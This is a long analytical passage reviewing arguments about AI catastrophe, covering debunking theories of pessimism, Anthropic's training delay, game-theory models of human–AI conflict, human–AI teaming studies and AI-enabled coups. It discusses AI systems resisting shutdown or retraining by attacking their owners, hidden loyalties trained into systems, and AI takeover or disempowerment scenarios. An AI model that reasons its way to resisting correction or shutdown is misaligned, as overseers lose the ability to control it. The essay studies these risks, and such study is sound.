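The economist Robin Hanson suspects that much of the fear is unease about descendants unlike ourselves. Values drift, so people from the distant past would find much of modern life appalling, and our distant descendants might appal us even without AI. Hanson regards AI as another kind of descendant and thinks people judge it by a stricter standard than they apply to their great-grandchildren.

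Hanson's suggestion is most convincing about people who dislike the idea of a superintelligence however well it behaves. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, since they welcome genetic engineering and hope that humans will become "more of who we wish to be". It also leaves out how the change would happen. A population's values can drift slowly without anyone being killed, but a machine couldn't turn the planet into computers for calculating pi without killing people. The suggestion is still conjecture, though it could be tested by asking pessimists how they would feel about a peaceful future full of strange but flourishing machines.

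### Closed communities

According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that techno-optimism and the transhumanism it supports owe less to science than to a political outlook friendly to authoritarianism and a new form of eugenics. Gebru and Torres are therefore mainly criticising optimists, although pessimists such as Yudkowsky come from the same circles and share the hope that technology could greatly improve human life. But we can't work out what an AI would do from the origins of an idea, and someone who rejects eugenics completely can still worry that a superintelligence would resist being switched off.

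O'Sullivan explains in more detail how the belief could spread without good evidence. He argues that a small circle of writers around Yudkowsky preferred thought experiments to data and developed an elaborate theory of machines that didn't exist. In his account, effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, then supplied money, research centres and a path into government, and young researchers followed the funding and prestige. He still credits the early theorists with clarifying questions about control and long-term risk.

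A community of this kind can come to agree simply because of who joins it, without anyone being dishonest or pressuring anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people read the pessimists' arguments and 100 find them convincing. Of those 100, 80 go to work on AI safety, as do 20 of the other 900. A survey of the field would then show that 80% of its members believe the arguments, even though 90% of the readers were not convinced.

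Agreement among AI safety researchers is weak evidence that they are right, because people who aren't worried about AI seldom enter the field. Many other fields have a similar selection effect. People who think earthquakes are unimportant seldom become seismologists, for example, but seismologists can check their ideas against a long record of earthquakes, and AI safety researchers have no comparable record.

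The surveys of AI researchers offer a partial test, because most of these researchers don't belong to the safety community. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 of them and found that most were not focused on an existential threat, which fits the view that the strongest fears come from a small group. But in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5% even among researchers who had given the subject little thought. Membership of a close-knit community can't easily explain why so many outsiders say 5%, though it may help explain why some people say 90%.

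### Money and influence

Andreessen's financial explanation uses an old idea from economics. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks sincere pessimists are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who want regulations that would keep out new competitors, along with researchers whose salaries depend on concern about the danger. He also suspects vanity, because warning that your invention could end the world is a way of saying how important it is.

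O'Sullivan agrees that the warnings serve the companies but disagrees about how. He argues that executives who present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians can attract enormous investment, keep decisions in their own hands and avoid regulation. As evidence that profit comes first, he cites OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire them, and the board reinstated Altman.

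Andreessen expects companies to spread fear in order to get regulation, while O'Sullivan expects them to spread it to avoid regulation. Both could be right about different companies or different laws. But if a company's support for a law confirms one theory and its opposition confirms the other, neither theory is easy to test.

Financial interest explains the cautious optimism of many AI executives much better than it explains the bleakest forecasts. An AI company benefits if people think its product will be immensely powerful and trust the company to build it safely. It doesn't benefit if people accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that nobody can build it safely, since the ban they propose would destroy its business. Financial interest also can't explain how the pessimistic view began, because Good had no AI company to promote when he decided in 1998 that machines would probably bring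 extinction.

### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test case because it both warns about AI and sells it. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

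A cynic could say that, if Amodei expected investors to dislike the delay, it suited the company to announce it only after they had paid. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. A cynic could instead say that the warning was good advertising. The rise doesn't establish that either, because investors may have been reacting to rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

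How much Anthropic gave up by delaying would be more informative than the share price. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others off the teams that build its models. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

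Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days. This difference does little to show whether the company is sincere or self-interested. A company that mainly wanted to restrain its rivals would do the same, but so might a sincerely worried company that thought waiting alone for three months would only put someone less careful in the lead.

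Amodei's behaviour before the share sale is harder to explain as marketing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), criticises Amodei's response in a September television interview when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If talk of extinction reliably attracted investors, a chief executive about to sell shares would have had good reason to give a more frightening answer.

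The interview followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI. In a post viewed more than 115 million times, Coxon wrote that those building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day those shares began trading.

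Someone who wanted to profit from fear of AI would have waited two months. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest, but his warning covered the whole industry. A determined critic could say that he wanted fame instead, but if staying shows greed and leaving shows vanity, no behaviour could count against the explanation. Andreessen makes the same complaint about the pessimists when he asks what evidence would prove them wrong.

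Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but kept his job. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan. This would be a strange thing to say if he were trying to reassure investors two months before a share sale.

These cases are good evidence that some people inside the companies are sincere, but they could still be wrong. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was alarmed mainly by what the pressure to race would lead to and by models becoming harder to monitor. Giving up shares makes it more credible that he believes what he says, but it doesn't make his predictions more accurate.

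Sincere pessimists do not always help the companies, contrary to Andreessen's theory. At least one has objected to a bill after noticing what the companies might gain from it. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

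### The debunking argument

Suppose the critics are right about at least one cause. They would still need to connect it to a conclusion, and the argument could run as follows:

1. Pessimists believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe because of some cause, such as temperament or money.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. Nothing else supports the belief.
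4. So there is no good reason to hold it.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the belief is false. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock has no good reason to think it's noon, but it may be noon anyway. If they can also see the sun directly overhead, the third premise fails, because they then have a good reason to think it's noon that doesn't depend on the clock.

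A debunking explanation can cancel the evidence that an expert's belief provides, but it can't do more than that. Suppose the arguments lead you to put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and then you learn that an expert is alarmed. If the expert would be alarmed in 80% of the cases where catastrophe is coming and 20% of those where it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 17%. If you then discover that the expert is so gloomy that the figure is 80% in both cases, the alarm is not evidence either way, so you should go back to 5% but have no reason to go lower.

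Debunking therefore weakens testimony but not arguments. It matters a great deal to anyone who worries about AI only because famous scientists do, but much less to someone who has looked at how often current models cheat, because that evidence doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Andreessen himself accepts that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", and goes on to argue that an AI is not alive and can't want anything.

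The first premise is poorly supported for every cause that critics have proposed. The available studies measure the attitudes of the general public, mostly with a single survey, and can't distinguish causes from effects. The second premise is more plausible for gloom, which would make people fear AI however safe it was, than for membership of a community. People may join a community after finding its arguments convincing, and they may find them convincing because the arguments are good. The third premise is the hardest to defend, since it requires rejecting all the evidence and reasoning behind the five premises, and a critic who can do that doesn't need a debunking explanation.

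A subtler version avoids some of these problems. If worried donors pay for most of the research on AI risk, they may get many studies that look for danger and few that look for safety. Evidence that seems to support their worry independently would then be partly a result of it. This is a reasonable concern about which questions get studied. But other people can repeat an experiment whoever paid for it, and the British government and commercial security companies have also caught AI systems cheating. The concern is more serious for questions that nobody can test, such as whether a superintelligence could take power. People have to rely mostly on judgement for those questions, so temperament and community can influence their answers most.

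### The same test for optimists and sceptics

Pessimists have psychological theories about their opponents too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that many AI researchers and executives have an obvious conflict of interest, because their careers, funding and shares depend on developing AI without restrictions. He compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He also suspects optimism bias, the tendency to think bad things are less likely to happen to oneself. Drawing on the risk researcher Seth Baum, he adds that superintelligence may threaten people's sense of their own worth, which gives them a reason to reject the idea even if it's true.

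These explanations share a weakness with the critics' theories about pessimists, which is that Yampolskiy offers analogies and does not measure how much any of these causes affects sceptics. He also compares scepticism about AI risk with climate change denial, because such scepticism contradicts a consensus among AI safety researchers. But a consensus is poor evidence if the people who disagree tend not to enter the field. He does concede that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, since nobody can yet test such a system.

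Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, are more careful about motives. They say they can't in good faith judge whether a sceptic has a hidden one, and instead sort sceptical arguments by the type of mistaken thinking involved. But this assumes that the sceptics are mistaken, which has to be shown before it is useful to explain why they went wrong.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that many were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. This suggests that some experts dismiss arguments they don't know well. But scepticism may also cause the unfamiliarity, since few people study the details of a theory they consider silly.

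The other study, *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, tried to measure an overly optimistic view that neglects AI's dangers. Among 543 participants in several countries, people who felt in control of their lives tended to have more of this optimism and a better opinion of AI. However, the measure overlapped strongly with simple questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively, so it may mainly measure whether they like AI. Researchers would also need to know how dangerous AI is before they could call this optimism excessive.

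Optimists also have something to gain from their belief. Andreessen, who invests in AI, says that it may be the best thing our civilisation has created. His suggestion that pessimists exaggerate AI's dangers to seem important applies equally to people who exaggerate its benefits. Anyone who hopes that the singularity will end ageing in their lifetime has a strong motive to believe that it will come soon and go well. Sceptics may be complacent because earlier predictions of human-level AI failed, or because they would rather governments focused on other problems. O'Sullivan, for example, wants more attention for workers whom algorithms already manage. None of this shows that the optimists or the sceptics are wrong.

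Money is an especially flexible explanation. Yampolskiy thinks it leads people in the industry to deny the danger, and Andreessen thinks it leads them to exaggerate it. Each can point to real people who fit his explanation. But if the same motive can produce either belief, we can't tell from the motive alone which way to correct for it.

People who reached a conclusion against their own interests and temperament would be more informative. Hinton came to fear a technology that he had spent his life developing, and Coxon gave up shares. The equivalent on the other side would be a safety researcher who decided that the danger was small and gave up a career built on it. Such people may well exist, but they are unlikely to make the news, whereas a researcher who resigns because AI could kill everyone can reach a hundred million people.

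## Humans and machines as rivals or partners

People who argue about the singularity tend to imagine humans and machines as either rivals or partners. Rivals have opposed interests, and one side wins. For example, Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* describes "a race for control between humans and machines". In a partnership, humans and machines share the same aims, and people keep contributing something that machines lack. That idea goes back at least to 1960, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined people and computers working together, as *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts.

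Humans and machines could have conflicting interests without being rivals, or shared aims without being partners. A road builder's interests conflict with those of the ants in the way, but the ants can't compete with the builder. A machine could share people's aims completely and need no help in pursuing them, which would make it more like a guardian than a partner.

### Humans and gorillas

The best-known argument for rivalry is an analogy called the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Humans evolved much bigger brains, and gorillas now survive only where people leave them enough forest. If people build something more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the gorillas' position.

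The gorilla analogy shows that a physically weaker species can come to control a stronger one's future, but it is much poorer evidence that humans and machines would be rivals. Humans never set out to defeat gorillas, and mostly harmed them by hunting them and taking their land. Gorillas also didn't build humans, train them or test them before releasing them, and humans never relied on gorillas for food or shelter. These differences all favour people, at least at first. Gorillas are also only one example, and humans have good reasons to keep bees alive despite being far more capable than them.

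Richards and colleagues think the comparison rests on a mistaken view of evolution, in which species fight for a place at the top. They argue that species form a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom, and that one species usually wipes out another by using up resources, hunting or changing the environment, rather than in a battle for dominance. None of this requires greater intelligence. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. About three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably more intelligent than a plant. Richards and colleagues think AI is in no position to do anything similar, because people supply everything it runs on. They consider mutual dependence much more likely than competition.

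The Devonian example supports the pessimists as much as it counts against them. The plants killed animals as a side effect of growing, without competing with them. If organisms with no brain could do that, the absence of competition between humans and machines is not very reassuring. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would harm people in much the same way.

Mutual dependence can also end. For thousands of years people fed and sheltered horses, and horses pulled their ploughs and carriages. Then engines began to do the same work more cheaply, and the number of horses in rich countries fell sharply within a few decades. This happened without any hostility towards horses, and they didn't die out, but how many there are now depends largely on how many people enjoy riding. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might decide humans were superfluous if the whole economy ran without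 them, but they think this is a long way off. So they disagree with the pessimists mainly about how long the dependence would last, which can't be determined from the history of other species.

### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to work out when humans and AI would fight even if they need each other. They consider an AI that plans strategically and has goals that conflict with people's. It is powerful enough that people can't be sure of controlling it, but not so powerful that it can be sure of defeating them.

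The law treats an AI as its owner's property. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, so the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has reason to stop the owner, along with any government that would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein count all these actions, even an ordinary shutdown, as attacks because each prevents the other side from pursuing its goals.

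The table below gives the payoffs with simpler numbers than theirs. The first number in each pair is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 3 by doing the same and 4 by attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 0 by staying peaceful and 1 by attacking. Attacking is therefore better for humans whatever the AI does, and the same reasoning applies to the AI. Both attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

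The interests of humans and machines are only partly opposed, so they aren't quite rivals. Both prefer peace to war, and neither does well when both attack.

The result depends on the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose. They assume that a successful attacker permanently removes its opponent and takes whatever survives, and that striking first is better than having to defend. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful party were only 2, neither side would have a reason to break the peace. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model is more useful for identifying the conditions for peace than for predicting a war.

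Several obvious solutions fail. No court could enforce a treaty between the two sides, because a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a case. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it if it already expects people to switch it off.

A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. With the payoffs above, the AI would need more than 1 to prefer obeying to fighting. If humans gave up that much of the 4 they get from having their own way, they would have less than 3 left and would do better to leave the AI alone. But an AI that is left alone does best by attacking, so the peace would collapse. If having their own way were worth 5 to humans, they could give up 1.5 and keep 3.5, and the arrangement would hold. It would hold only as long as people kept exploiting the AI, because the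 AI would gain by attacking if they stopped.

### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have. An AI that wanted computing power for its own purposes could then offer to design a vaccine in exchange for some. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and each would leave both sides better off. Suppose that trade of this kind raises the value of peace from 3 to 5:

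| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trade** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 4 instead of 5, so neither side has a reason to start a war. But mutual attack is also stable, because a side that stops fighting while the other continues gets 0 instead of 1.

Which of the two happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose humans think the AI will trade with probability p. Trading gives them 5p on average, and attacking gives them 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Trading is better only if p is more than one half, so two sides that slightly distrust each other would still go to war. If the gains from trade raised the value of peace from 5 to 10, p would only have to exceed one in seven. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to be very large, and they think passing a law on AI rights would itself signal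 that humans intended to trade.

In their own model, each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, so trading becomes worth more than attacking after 1,667 deals. They leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the value of the attack. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within a year would have good reason to discount the future much more steeply.

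There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but neither case involved one side rapidly becoming far more capable than the other.

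Suppose the AI becomes so strong that attacking peaceful humans would bring it 10, while every other payoff stays the same. It now gains 5 by breaking the peace. Humans expect this and would rather get 1 than 0, so they attack too. Peace fails even though only the AI's incentives have changed. In reality, an AI that strong would probably also get more than 1 from a war.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could defeat people with almost no losses and would need nothing from them. If the first AI considered for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They would therefore not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

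This limitation is serious because an intelligence explosion could raise the AI's payoff from 4 to 10, perhaps quickly. The proposal therefore offers the least protection in the case that pessimists fear most. People who expected the rise would also have a reason to attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade would outweigh this temptation, but they also note that their peaceful outcome requires trade with no fixed end. If both sides know roughly when the AI will stop needing people, the promise of future trade is worth much less.

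### Whether people would still have something to sell

The value of trade could also fall if people had nothing left to offer. Salib and Goldstein think this might take much longer than most people assume, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is better at the job, but doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the accountant.

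An AI might hire people for the same reason, even if it were better than them at everything. Suppose its goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and it is short of computer chips. Any computing power it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. It could benefit from paying people to look after the servers, because people don't need chips to live.

But people do need energy. If the AI is short of energy instead, keeping human workers alive uses up its scarcest resource, and Salib and Goldstein agree that their argument then fails. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. It means that both sides gain at some wage, but this wage could be less than the price of food. Horses can still pull carts, for example, but very few are now kept for that work.

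### What happens when people and AI work together

A partnership in which people have a lasting role is easier to test, because researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. Most of these experiments compare the team with a person working alone, which isn't enough to show that the person contributes anything, because the AI might have done better by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two working together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

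The outcome depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, shows the pattern clearly:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
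| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. If that's right, the outlook for partnership is poor, because AI will outperform people at more and more tasks as it improves, and people will then make the results worse by overruling it.

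Most of the AI in those experiments was of an older type that can only classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review with experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The two reviews' estimates of this shortfall are too imprecise to establish that it has grown. The newer estimate also uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

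Both reviews leave some hope for partnership. In the newer one, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Asking someone to second-guess a complete answer from a better performer may be a bad way to use a person. Vaccaro and colleagues divided their own work between people and AI. AI agents searched through 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers set the rules and checked 30 papers at each stage.

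The experiments may also have given people too little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Teams seemed to do somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence was tentative. But learning when to trust an AI takes time, and a company may replace the model before its users have learned when to trust it.

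The average has clear exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and even a far weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised it by 16. The most successful users asked for what they needed, checked for errors and judged well when to rely on the answer. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people's ability to correct its mistakes is weak evidence that they could correct the mistakes of a system far more capable than humans.

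### What happened in chess

Chess has one of the longest records of people working with machines that can beat them. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 and later promoted a form of the game in which each player uses a computer. These human-computer teams became known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in tournaments between 2005 and 2008, they outperformed both the best humans and the best programs. The programs were already superhuman by then, so a person can add something to a machine that plays better than they do.

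The human role shrank as the programs improved. At first, people handled the strategy and left the calculation to the computer. Kasparov later described the human's job as "quality control", which meant checking that the computer's moves fitted the plan.

Draws have become the usual result in correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and can consult chess programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, a leading player, calls the game a canary in the coal mine for other fields. Before strong programs were available, the best players won often. Hans Berliner took the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, and as late as 1996 Edwards won a major event with nine more. In the 32nd world championship, which Edwards won, 119 of the 136 games ended in draws. The blog post *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) points out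 that most of the other results came from one player's withdrawal. It counts only three games with a real winner, two of which were decided by a single blunder.

Edwards still thinks he contributed something. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he recommends steering the game towards blocked positions that leave room for long manoeuvres, even when the program rates them as exactly level. But he also advises setting aside human preferences. He loves one opening for Black but avoids it in correspondence play because it risks a loss.

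These draws don't prove that people add nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as many players believe, the best players have little room to show an advantage. Entering a program with no human help would be a better test. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against treating the history of centaurs as a simple success or failure. It concludes that a human contribution can become useless or harmful at one stage while people find new ways to contribute elsewhere.

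Shoresh's own experiment suggests that machines could replace the human half of a centaur even if human-like moves remained useful. He paired a strong chess program with Maia, a program that imitates human play. In principle, choosing the right program for each move could produce much better chess than either alone. A chess expert could identify only a small part of this advantage, and a neural network trained to make the choice did better.

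Chess is a poor guide in one respect, because the rules fix the aim of the game. In most work, somebody has to decide what is worth doing, and people are likely to remain the best authority on what they want. But deciding what to do is a different role from doing it, just as airline passengers choose where to go without helping to fly the plane. People could stop contributing to the work and still decide what it was for, provided that the AI did what they asked. They could also go on doing useful work without having any say. The experiments measure how much people contribute, which doesn't determine whether they stay in control.

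### Whether a partner shares your aims

A partnership also requires shared aims, and good teamwork in an experiment is little evidence of those, because the experimenter sets the goal and the AI usually has no opportunity to pursue a different one. In *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025) discuss AI systems that help people reason through a problem rather than just carry out a task. One of their examples is an AI that nudges a policymaker towards policies that benefit its developer. The AI could give excellent advice on most subjects, so the policymaker would have good reason to consider it a partner. The developer's interests would still conflict with the policymaker's, even if the AI had no aims of its own.

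Working closely with AI can also make people less useful partners. Oktar and colleagues worry that a doctor who always consults an AI may get worse at thinking of possible diagnoses. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, find similar concerns in research on medicine, journalism, education and defence. The concerns are that people start approving suggestions without checking them, lose skills they no longer practise and become unsure who is responsible for mistakes. Both papers mainly classify risks and don't measure how common they are. But if the skills do fade, people could contribute less even if AI stopped improving.

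### Merging with machines

Kurzweil and others hope to avoid the problem by merging people with computers, so that there are no longer two sides. Implants might well help people remember or communicate, but they would not necessarily preserve a human role. If the computer part of a merged mind were far better at nearly everything, the brain would slow down a system that could do better without it, like the human in a centaur (a human-computer team). Someone would also have to ensure that the computer part acted on the person's goals, so merging would not avoid the alignment problem. And the technology would have to be ready before a superintelligence was. Implants would spread more slowly than AI, because surgeons have to operate on people one at a time, while companies can copy a new model onto thousands of computers in a day.

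### Humans as a single party

Describing humans and machines as rivals or partners assumes that humans are one party with one interest. Salib and Goldstein make this assumption openly, following older models of war in which each country is a single player. But their argument for expecting a conflict depends on differences between people. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefits, while anyone might suffer if the AI retaliates. The company could therefore choose to attack even when most people would be better off trading with the AI.

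Partnership between humans and machines can also benefit some people and harm others. When a hospital adopts an AI system, it may save money while its doctors get less practice and any mistakes harm its patients. The payoff table doesn't show who benefits, even for the peaceful outcome. A payoff of 5 to humans could mean that everyone prospers, or that the owners of a few companies become immensely rich and everybody else gets nothing.

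## Dangers that neither rivalry nor partnership describes

Treating humanity as a single party makes it easy to miss dangers that come from conflicts among people, or from their ordinary choices and mistakes. None of the four dangers below requires an AI to have goals of its own, and in some of them every AI works as intended.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

Anyone seizing a country by force has always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its army and police, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out, and people can refuse orders. The paper adds that AI appeals to governments partly because a system under firm control doesn't take bribes,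 build its own following or object on grounds of conscience. Those qualities are useful in a tax office, but they would also help someone carry out a coup.

AI would also make a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a planned coup has a 1% chance of warning somebody. If 500 people know, the chance that nobody gives a warning is less than 1%. If five people know and AI does the rest of the work, the chance is about 95%.

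The plotters could get their AI in several ways. A president could order the army's systems to obey the president personally, even when this is illegal. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty, which tests might not detect, into systems the company sells to the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup and break into their opponents' networks. An intelligence explosion would make the last method much more dangerous, because a company a few months ahead could have systems far better than anyone else's.

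Plotters could not stage a coup this way with the AI of 2026, because it can't replace most of the soldiers and officials whose help they would need. They would also face opponents with AI of their own. LeCun's argument that well-behaved systems could stop a dangerous one applies here too, as long as no group is far ahead.

A power struggle could also start without anyone planning it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a scenario in which robotics companies automate their own mines and factories until they no longer depend on the rest of the economy. Staff who support the elected government leave, and those who remain grow more loyal to their employer than to their country. A clash over a spy drone then turns into a war between companies and governments. This is a story, with no evidence that it is likely, but it shows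 how a group could acquire the means to seize power before anyone in it wanted to.

The conflict in all these cases is between a small group and everyone else. Someone who worries only about machines defeating humans would see nothing wrong, because humans are still giving the orders. The hope for a partnership between humans and AI doesn't address the danger either, since the plotters and their AI already work well together.

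This danger also complicates efforts to make AI safe. An AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize power. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, but it would then need some ability to resist the people in charge of it. A system with badly chosen goals could use the same ability to resist correction.

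### Losing influence without an attack

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any attack. Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, and they ask why. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer. The other part, which they think people underestimate because they have never seen it missing, is that these institutions can't function without human beings. The argument for governments runs as follows:

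1. A government needs people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. It therefore has reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them.
2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more of this work. Companies and agencies that keep using people fall behind those that don't.
3. Less money goes to workers as wages, so a smaller share of tax comes from them.
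4. The government now loses less by neglecting people or ignoring their protests.
5. Those who profit from the change use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

Workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new tasks the economy creates.

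Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less answerable to them. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, authoritarian governments needed an educated workforce, and the researchers consider this a substantial reason why both countries became democracies within two generations. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners also have considerable political influence in many countries without doing paid work. So institutions can keep serving people they don't depend on, at least when those people can vote and the institutions were sound to begin with.

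An obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would not solve the problem, because people living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them economically. The remedy could still work, but only if people kept control of the state.

Culture could change in a similar way. An idea that harmed its believers badly enough used to die out with them, which limited the damage. That limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another. Kulveit and colleagues mention Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and users' posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and even another company's model would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character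 spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

The loss of influence might not feel like a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while losing their say over where civilisation is going. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. This condition is sensible because people often delegate decisions without losing control. For example, a company's owners can replace the director even though they don't run the company from day to day.

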